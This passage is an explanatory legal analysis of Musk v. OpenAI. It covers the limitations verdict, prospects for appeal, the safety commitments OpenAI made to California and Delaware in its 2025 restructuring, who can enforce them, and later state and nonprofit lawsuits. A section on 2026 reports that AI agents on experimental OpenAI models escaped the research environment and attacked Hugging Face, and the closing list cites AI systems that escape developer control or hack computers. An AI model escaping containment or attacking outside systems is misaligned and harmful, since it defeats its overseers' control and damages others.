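|---|---|---|
| Injunction against the conversion | Would have frozen OpenAI's corporate form and major assets until trial | None on the testing or release of models |
| Up to $134 billion for the nonprofit | Would have given the charity more to spend | The charity could have paid for safety research but would not have had to |
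| Removal of Altman and Brockman | Would have changed OpenAI's leadership | Would have depended on their successors |
| Reversal of the restructuring | Would have restored an earlier structure | Might have reduced pressure from investors, depending on how far back the judge went |

Musk could have asked for an order closer to the evidence, one barring OpenAI from releasing any model until the deployment safety board had reviewed it. That would have addressed what Murati and Campbell described, and a judge could have checked whether OpenAI obeyed. But the order would have been hard to derive from a trust whose terms, on Musk's own account, were nonprofit status and open source.

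Reversing the restructuring could even have removed a safeguard for the public. The operating company's 2025 certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and that duty could have disappeared along with the company unless the judge had written it into her own order.

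## Why the claims failed as too late

Gonzalez Rogers never had to choose among those orders, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations sets how long a person has to file a claim after a wrong. Legislatures set these limits because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people who have invested in a company or taken a job there eventually need to know that nobody will undo the deal behind it.

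### How long Musk had

In California, the time limit for suing depends on the claim. The limit for breach of charitable trust is three years, the Daily Journal reported. For unjust enrichment, Musk had only two. He had conceded that this claim rested on quasi-contract and not on fraud, which has a three-year limit, so the judge applied the two-year limit for obligations that are not in writing, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

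The limitations period usually begins when the last element of the claim occurs, which may be the breach or the harm it causes. Because it would be unfair for the victim of a hidden wrong to lose a claim before learning of it, the discovery rule delays the start until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it.

The words "has reason to" mean that the period can start before a plaintiff knows all the facts. A donor who sees her charity's building up for sale, for example, cannot wait ten years and then excuse the delay by saying she never asked why. Lawyers call this inquiry notice. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who suspects wrongdoing must look for the facts, and that the period runs while she does.

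Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so its cut-off was 5 August 2021. The unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit, so its cut-off was 5 August 2022. Musk added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November 2024, so the cut-off for the claim that it aided a breach was 14 November 2021. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known of the wrong before its cut-off.

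The American Bazaar (2026) reported the same three dates. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) summarized the verdict form as giving August 2021 for every claim against OpenAI and its leaders. The later date for unjust enrichment is probably right, because it matches the two-year period in the judge's order. The difference would matter only if Musk had first learned enough to sue between August 2021 and August 2022, and neither side claimed he had.

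| Date | Event | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled" | OpenAI was still only a nonprofit |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, and Musk does not reply | Musk had a document describing the planned for-profit |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends a draft announcement of the "capped-profit" company, and Musk does not reply | Musk had notice that investors could earn a return |
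| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the partnership, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it | Musk knew the for-profit arm existed |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | The commercial partnership was public |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | Musk made much the same complaint as in his lawsuit |
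| 5 August 2021 | Cut-off for charitable trust | Three years before the suit |
| 14 November 2021 | Cut-off for the claim against Microsoft | Three years before Musk added it |
| 5 August 2022 | Cut-off for unjust enrichment | Two years before the suit |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | The event from which Musk dated his discovery |

The events OpenAI relied on all fall before the first cut-off date, and the one Musk relied on falls after the last. If Musk knew enough to sue when he complained about Microsoft in September 2020, he had until September 2023 to sue over the trust and until September 2022 to sue for unjust enrichment. His first lawsuit, filed in state court in February 2024, would have been too late for both claims.

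### When Musk knew enough

Before trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had discovered the alleged wrongdoing in either 2017 or 2019. The earlier date rested on his own testimony that he had felt tricked. But a claim for breach of trust cannot arise before the breach, and OpenAI had no for-profit arm in 2017. Gonzalez Rogers also thought that Musk's suspicion did not settle the discovery date for the fraud claim, because Altman and Brockman had reassured him afterwards.

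The argument that the time limit began running in 2019 was much stronger. Altman had sent Musk the plans twice, and people close to Musk had also heard about them. Musk's one recorded reply, about having no financial interest, shows that he understood there was a for-profit arm in which someone could have one. OpenAI added that Musk had proposed attaching the laboratory to Tesla in February 2018, so he already knew of the idea of commercial funding.

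Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him too little to see where it was going. He called its public disclosures "bare bones" and the profit cap "illusory". In March 2019, Altman told him that the new company had raised its first round, led by Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, and that all investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit". But the cap was above $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk how high the cap was, or had told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

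This is a fair complaint about candour, but it is weaker under the discovery rule. Someone who is told that a charity has set up a company for investors has reason to ask what the company will own and how much the investors can make. Musk could have asked Altman, who was writing to him. Musk kept paying the rent until September 2020, which can support either side, because he may still have believed in the mission or may have known about the for-profit and not minded.

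Musk's posts of September 2020 are harder to explain. Responding to reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote that this "does seem like the opposite of open". He later accused OpenAI of betraying its commitments to openness and independence from a large company. He may not have known the size of the profit cap in 2020, but he evidently thought OpenAI had already abandoned those commitments.

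According to the Daily Journal, Musk argued that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed OpenAI's profit caps, and that until then the breach was not complete or he was not aware of it. But under the terms described in the judge's order, Microsoft's return on that investment was still limited, if only loosely.

Dating the breach to 2023 also meant that the transfer of staff and technology in 2019 was not a breach, which would have given Musk less reason to claim the value that had grown out of it. But if he called the transfer the theft, he needed a good explanation for not having noticed it.

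Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide before trial whether the fraud claims were too late. Whether a plaintiff had notice of fraud is a question for whoever decides the facts, and a party seeking a ruling without trial faces what an earlier appeal decision called "an extremely difficult burden". In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that the fraud claims were late, but it challenged the charitable trust claim only on standing and on whether a trust existed. The January 2026 order therefore did not analyse when time began to run on the trust claim, which later failed on that point at trial.

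### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The lawyers made their closing arguments on 14 May, Bloomberg reported. The jurors, six women and three men, had heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of live testimony, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. They had to answer eight questions, beginning with the time limits. They deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 in the morning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

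The jury unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI and its leaders were brought too late. It deliberated for an hour and 53 minutes, which is short after a three-week trial, but the question of timing depended largely on a few dated messages, and once jurors had answered it, they didn't need to complete the rest of the verdict form.

Although the verdict was advisory, Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public. She added that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

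Accounts differ on how the claim against Microsoft failed. The Daily Journal reported that the jury found for Microsoft on the time limit too, while Law360 reported that the jurors did not need to reach the claim. Piedmont Exedra wrote that it failed because the claim against OpenAI had failed. Under any of these accounts, nobody decided whether Microsoft had knowingly helped with a breach.

No one decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached one. The jurors also did not rule on OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which can bar a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the matter. OpenAI based that defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

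Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the defence "technical". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one" and that Musk had been sitting on his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt is right that the jury weighed evidence and rejected Musk's account of what he knew. But the jurors only had to decide when Musk knew or should have known about his claims. They made no finding about why he waited, and a plaintiff with good motives would have lost on the same dates.

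### Whether the ruling lets charities be looted

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said that "creating a precedent to loot charities is incredibly destructive to charitable giving", the American Bazaar reported. He also accused the judge of using the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The verdict concerned what one donor knew and does not bind other courts. The discovery rule is also meant to stop people from escaping liability by hiding what they have done. If a charity's directors secretly moved its money to themselves and forged the accounts, the three-year limit would not start running until someone entitled to sue could have found out.

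A narrower version of Musk's complaint is stronger. OpenAI disclosed that it had a for-profit arm but disclosed little about how high the cap was or how much was transferred. If disclosing the outline is enough to start the limitations period, an organisation can announce a change in general, reassuring terms, withhold most of the detail, and wait for the period to expire. Donors would have to treat every reassuring announcement as a possible breach. Few have Musk's money or his access to the chief executive, and an ordinary donor who reads that "the mission comes first" may not know what to ask.

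The usual reply is that time limits protect everyone, including charities that have done nothing wrong. By August 2024, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, and employees had accepted shares as part of their pay. Undoing the 2019 transfer in 2020 would have affected far fewer people. Microsoft used this kind of argument after the verdict, when it told Goldman (2026) that "the facts and the timeline in this case have long been clear" (*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

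OpenAI also replied that Musk had waited too long to sue, an argument that fits him better than it fits donors in general. He had lawyers and had complained publicly in 2020, but he sued only after founding a competitor. A donor who had trusted Altman's assurances and learned of the transfers from a newspaper in 2023 could have better justified the delay. The verdict therefore does less damage to charitable giving than Musk suggested, partly because he was unusually well informed for a donor. It also did not prevent the attorneys general from acting, since they have their own powers and time limits.

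### Missions that change by steps

Musk's argument about degrees failed, but it describes a real difficulty. A suit in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the partnership, would probably have looked premature. Microsoft had not yet invested, and OpenAI would have answered that charities may own businesses, that the nonprofit was in control and that the mission came ahead of returns. Musk later wrote in his own state complaint that the partnership had been set up to support the nonprofit's work.

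If the three-year period for suing over the charity's assets began with that announcement in March 2019, it ended in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that point, most people had no idea what the assets were worth.

A laboratory could gradually weaken a safety promise in the same way. It might promise its donors "thorough" testing, then spend six months on its first model, five on the next and four on the one after. No single reduction is clearly a breach. When testing is down to two weeks, the breach may be obvious, but the laboratory can say that its critics have known about the trend for years. The donors who watched most closely would be in the weakest position, because their letters and posts would show when they first became worried. Donors can ask for a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the filing period while the two sides talk, but the laboratory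 does not have to sign one.

The California Supreme Court explained the state's two doctrines for repeated wrongs in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cited for the discovery rule. In that case, a customer who leased copiers complained that Canon kept charging him for test copies its technicians made. He had noticed the problem years before he sued.

The first doctrine, continuing violation, lets a court treat a series of small harms as one wrong that ends with the last of them. It suits injuries that are hard to recognise until they have accumulated, which is how Musk described his own. The court refused to apply it to the copier customer because each charge was a separate wrong he could have sued over. OpenAI could make the same argument about the 2019 partnership and each of Microsoft's investments, which were separate, dated transactions.

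Under the second, continuous accrual, each new breach of a recurring duty starts its own filing period. This saved the customer's claim, but only for charges within that period. It might have let Musk challenge the January 2023 investment, but not what happened in 2019. His claim to as much as $134 billion would then have been much harder to support, because it traced OpenAI's value back to his early gifts. He would also have had to show that the 2023 deal was a new breach and not just a consequence of the old one. OpenAI's duty to use charitable assets for their purpose is arguably a continuing one, which helps him, but a one-time transfer of those assets is less like a recurring monthly charge.

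Trust law offers another possible way around the time limit. Where someone has deliberately created a trust, courts have often held that the time limit on beneficiaries' claims does not start until the trustee openly repudiates the trust. OpenAI has never done so and has always said that it remains faithful to its mission, so this rule would keep old claims alive for as long as it went on saying so. Musk would have difficulty relying on the rule because he claimed to be the donor, not a beneficiary, and because by 2020 he had in effect accused OpenAI of abandoning its purpose.

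Under any of these doctrines, a court must still identify what was promised. It can decide whether a breach is new only if it knows what the duty required at each date, and Musk had no gift document that set this out.

### The prospects of an appeal

Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) quoted him as writing that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury had already decided a similar question against him.

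He might have had to wait to appeal, because federal courts normally allow an appeal only after final judgment on every claim in a case, and the phase-two claims were unresolved. A judge can enter final judgment on some claims early if she finds no just reason for delay, and the loser then has 30 days to file a notice of appeal. Molo said he expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers to allow the appeal before the remaining claims were resolved, Piedmont Exedra reported.

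After the verdict, the judge suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because whether he sued in time is a question of fact. Appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves but rarely overturn findings of fact. The advisory jury slightly complicates this. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury helps legitimize a trial's outcome, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

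The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's findings rather than the jury's. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to find the facts herself and state them. Law360 reported on the day of the verdict that a written ruling was still to come. Musk could argue that the judge did not decide independently, since she said she had always intended to accept the verdict. That argument would have limited force, because she had heard the same testimony and said that the evidence supported the result.

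Musk would have a better chance on appeal if he could show an error of law. He could argue, for example, that learning of a capped for-profit in 2019 cannot start the limitations period for a different breach in 2023. His expert also criticised the October 2025 restructuring, which happened after he sued, so a complaint about it could not have been too late when he filed. OpenAI would answer that these were later stages of a change he had known about for years. Even a successful appeal would only return the case to the trial court, where a judge or jury would still have to decide whether there was a trust.

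### Phase two and OpenAI's counterclaims

Nine of Musk's claims, some of them shared with his company xAI, were left for phase two. Most arise under federal and California competition law, including claims about monopolisation, exclusive dealing, selling below cost, agreements that restrain trade and acquisitions that reduce competition. The others are for unfair competition and false advertising. None depends on a charitable trust, and the verdict on timing did not resolve them.

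The trial may have made the antitrust claims harder to win. Witnesses spent three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and Gonzalez Rogers said afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry", according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*. This competition makes it harder to show that OpenAI and Microsoft have shut rivals out, though it does not rule out an unlawful agreement between the two.

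OpenAI has countersued Musk for unfair competition and for interfering with its prospective business relationships. It accuses him of a "years-long harassment campaign" in which he used lawsuits, social media and press statements to damage the company and help xAI. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims in August 2025, The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI would have to prove them at a separate trial. The May verdict that Musk sued too late does not establish that he was harassing the company.

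On 1 July 2026, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (MLex, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. A mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a result. The talks were to cover the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", which would include the charitable trust claim if she had not yet entered judgment on it. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk won an order later that month that could lead to a hearing for his antitrust claims, though Gonzalez Rogers's scepticism left their prospects unclear.

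As of early December 2026, the May dismissal still stood, and no settlement, second trial or Ninth Circuit ruling had been reported. Musk and OpenAI could still settle the whole dispute privately. If they did, no court would rule in this lawsuit on whether OpenAI had kept to its founding purpose.

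## Who can enforce OpenAI's safety commitments since the 2025 restructuring

A settlement between Musk and OpenAI would not bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit on the public's behalf. Both used that power in October 2025, before Musk's case reached a jury, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for written commitments about safety and control. A court could enforce these commitments without deciding what the founders promised one another in 2015, but very few people can ask a court to do so.

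### How OpenAI came to keep nonprofit control

OpenAI had to satisfy two states because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned restructuring. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had started his review about six months earlier, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

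Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan would have put most of OpenAI's work beyond the supervision of the attorneys general.

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to one or more nonprofits with independent boards (*Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI*, 2025). Eight days later, in an open letter to both attorneys general, Not For Private Gain instead asked them to keep the existing nonprofit in charge of the business. More than 30 experts signed, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories included three Nobel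 laureates: Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

The signatories compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project to pay for other good causes. They also wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI had defended the plan by saying that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The letter argued that the board could already consider investors' interests when this served the mission, so the change would only free it to favour them when doing so did not serve the mission. OpenAI's later fundraising partly supports this argument, since the business kept a nonprofit parent, with reduced powers, and press reports still valued it at $852 billion in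 the spring of 2026. But OpenAI had dropped its profit caps by then, and investors may have cared more about those than about who appointed the directors.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and announced that its nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Not For Private Gain said this "might be a step in the right direction" but wanted details. Ten days later OpenAI told Bonta in a reply that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI also acknowledged in the reply that the nonprofit's oversight had deterred investors, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a critical account posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

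In November 2025 Not For Private Gain compared the result with what had gone before.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Approval of safety decisions, and power to appoint and remove directors |
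| Attorneys general's oversight | Over the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new commitments |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, beyond its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

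The campaign called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Its table supports both judgements. The nonprofit kept much of what it would have lost under the first plan, but had less control than in 2019. It also lost the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could decide not to sell it, but the new arrangement ended that exclusion.

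### Whether Musk's lawsuit changed the plan

The May reversal came two months after Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk an injunction but offered to try his claim about the conversion early. The lawsuit may have put pressure on OpenAI, but the timing fits other explanations just as well, because both attorneys general were investigating and the two campaigns had written to them a few weeks before the reversal.

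The people who made the decision credit the states. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and did not mention Musk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in November that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with Delaware and California. Neither account is neutral, since elected officials like to take credit for concessions and OpenAI did not want to credit a man who was suing it. OpenAI's May reply to Bonta "heavily targets" Musk, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. The company plainly had him in mind, but the reply does not show that it changed the plan because of him.

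The evidence that Musk's takeover bid had an effect is better. *Not For Private Gain* noted a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted bid. The final agreement gave the nonprofit similar powers over the board. The bid may also have raised the value of the nonprofit's stake. Press reports in January 2025 valued the proposed stake at about $30 billion, and Musk's group then offered $97.4 billion for all the nonprofit's assets. When OpenAI later proposed a stake of $100 billion, the consumer group Public Citizen asked the states to reject that too, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. The final stake was $130 billion. However, OpenAI's valuation was rising throughout, and nobody has published evidence of what caused the increase in the stake.

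Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff objected to the result, saying the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). California's agreement did not affect Musk's suit, because the parties specified that it would not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

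### The safety terms

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The two states' safety terms are nearly identical.

OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding "safety and security issues". Suppose a model is ready to sell, but its testers want two more months, and the delay would cost $1 billion. OpenAI's directors could not weigh the lost $1 billion, although directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could. They could still consider how the model might help patients or students during those two months, because that is part of the mission.

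The rule applies to everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides, but the memorandum does not otherwise define a safety issue. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering other decisions on which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. It is also unclear whether the rule covers budget decisions. Cutting the computing power available for testing, for example, is both a financial and a safety decision, and the directors would initially decide how to classify it.

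The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company it reviews. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, a contract between the two must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including information about safety.

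The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's detailed powers. OpenAI had not published that resolution when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal, so outsiders could not tell exactly what the committee may demand.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the special voting shares through which the Foundation appoints directors, or the move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but with no set number of days. For the 21-day reviews, the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

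None of this gives Bonta an express veto. To stop a change he objected to, he would have to persuade a judge, and he and OpenAI agreed to take their disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", and his decision not to object in 2025 depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he could revisit it if the company had misled him.

The memorandum does not guarantee permanent nonprofit control. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds the special voting shares, called Class N stock, and the memorandum allows its board to give them up. Doing so could undo much of the rest of the agreement. It would probably count as a change of control, which requires notice, and the directors would still have to show that it served the mission.

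### Who can enforce which commitment

| Who | What they can enforce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | The memorandum, and the Foundation directors' duties to the mission | Nobody can make the attorney general sue |
| Delaware's attorney general | Delaware's conditions, and the same directors' duties | The same |
| The Foundation's board | Safety decisions, through its committee, and the choice of the company's directors | Most of its members also run the company |
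| One director of the Foundation | Breach of trust or self-dealing by fellow directors | Must be in office when the suit begins |
| Shareholders with 2 percent of the company | The directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit | Courts defer to most balancing decisions |
| Users, employees and the general public | Nothing directly | Can only petition the attorneys general |

California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust or to recover a charity's property, compared with the three years Musk had. If a claim arose when OpenAI announced its for-profit partnership in March 2019, the state could bring it until March 2029. The memorandum sets no deadline for suing over its own terms. It lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from its commitments without asking a court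 or the public.

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations lets only shareholders sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or together. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. Microsoft, which received 27 percent in the restructuring, and the Foundation both qualify. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $20 million of stock, whichever is less. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. After a listing, a fairly small fund that cared about safety could afford enough stock to sue.

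A shareholder suit would still probably lose. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Most shareholders also want a return, so Not For Private Gain predicted that such suits would push directors towards profit. On safety issues, OpenAI's certificate should block that pressure, because it requires directors to consider only the mission on those issues, not balance it against shareholders' interests.

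Shareholders can also act more directly by dismissing the company's directors with two thirds of the votes, though investors other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposed a dismissal with its 26 percent, holders of about nine tenths of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation alone would choose the replacement. These rules protect the Foundation fairly well, but less so as its share falls.

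The Foundation's stake was 26 percent in October 2025 and has probably fallen since. At the trial in May 2026, Microsoft's lawyer estimated the stake's value at $200 billion, about 23 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation at the time. Selling new shares dilutes existing owners, so the stake can shrink as a percentage while it grows in dollars. Dilution doesn't affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock.

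The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI called the extra equity significant but had not disclosed the amount by November 2025. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which could influence the committee that decides whether to hold back a model.

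### The criticisms and the replies

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in October that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman's claim is slightly too broad, since the nonprofit's board removed Altman in November 2023, but Altman's quick return supports the rest of his point.

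Critics worry most about the overlap between the two boards. A director who approves a sales target as a member of the company's board may also have to stop the product as a member of the Foundation's. Under the memorandum, directors with both roles must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help an honest director notice a conflict but cannot remove it. The company's own chief compliance officer provides the training with outside counsel.

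On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as the extra Foundation-only director the states required. The *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum and complained that it came about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. The complaint about timing is weak, since the Foundation met the deadline with someone qualified for the work. The "bare minimum" criticism is stronger, because two directors out of 11 cannot outvote the rest.

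The committee also lacks resources. Its members are part-time directors who review a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to give them full-time staff and consultants, and suggested that the states require a written record of the committee's reasoning for each important decision. Without such a record, an attorney general who suspected that the committee had approved a model for commercial reasons would have little evidence to use in court.

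The memorandum addresses part of this problem. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, the Foundation's board decides, and the company must supply them free. The committee could therefore get more help if the board asked for it, but most of the board's members are also directors of the company that would have to provide it.

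Critics also worry that an attorney general with this discretion might hesitate to stop a release that mattered to a large local employer. California bargained for jobs as well as safety. Its agreement commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, and the preamble emphasizes the company's tax revenue and hiring. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described the deal as settling the state's investigation on terms that worried experts and advocates.

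In response, Attorney General Bonta promised "a close eye", and Attorney General Jennings said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The agreement gives them more regular information than before. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year, and the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain thought this could produce more oversight in practice, even though the states' authority now covers less of the business.

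### What the states did in 2026

The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. California later sued, and its Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards during testing and had missed signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping.

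The attack exposed a gap in the 2025 terms. The committee's most explicit power is to halt a release, but these models did harm before OpenAI released them. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development", so it could probably have demanded a more secure test environment. It is less clear whether the committee could order the company to stop training a model.

Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office's lawsuit named both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. He brought it under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under charity law. The public nuisance law forbids conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community.

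His choice makes sense because a charity case over the attack would require him to prove that directors had neglected the mission, and they could answer that they had relied on the company's engineers. In an unfair competition case, he can focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public, and he can also seek civil penalties. But this means the official with the broadest power over OpenAI's mission turned to laws that apply to any business. Reportedly, neither state had sued to enforce the 2025 agreements by early December 2026.

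Other states have no OpenAI charity to supervise and have relied on general law from the start. Florida sued in June 2026, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, seeking, among other things, an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

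After Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. In Claims Journal's account, he did not say that the Foundation's committee had required the pause. He said OpenAI was willing to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

### A lawsuit that needs no founding mission

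On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a judge to stop unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs therefore don't need to show that a defendant had a charitable mission, which Google and Meta never did. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, signed Not For Private Gain's 2025 open letter.

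Musk treated OpenAI's early statements as promises. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofit plaintiffs instead use the companies' statements as admissions, to show that the companies knew of the danger. They quote Altman's remark in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. This argument does not depend on whether anyone relied on the statements or gave money because of them.

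A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue under this law. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss by an organisation that had spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A safety group that could never enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose may therefore have standing under this law because of its own expenses.

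The plaintiffs must still show that the companies are breaking the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) listed five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
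- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

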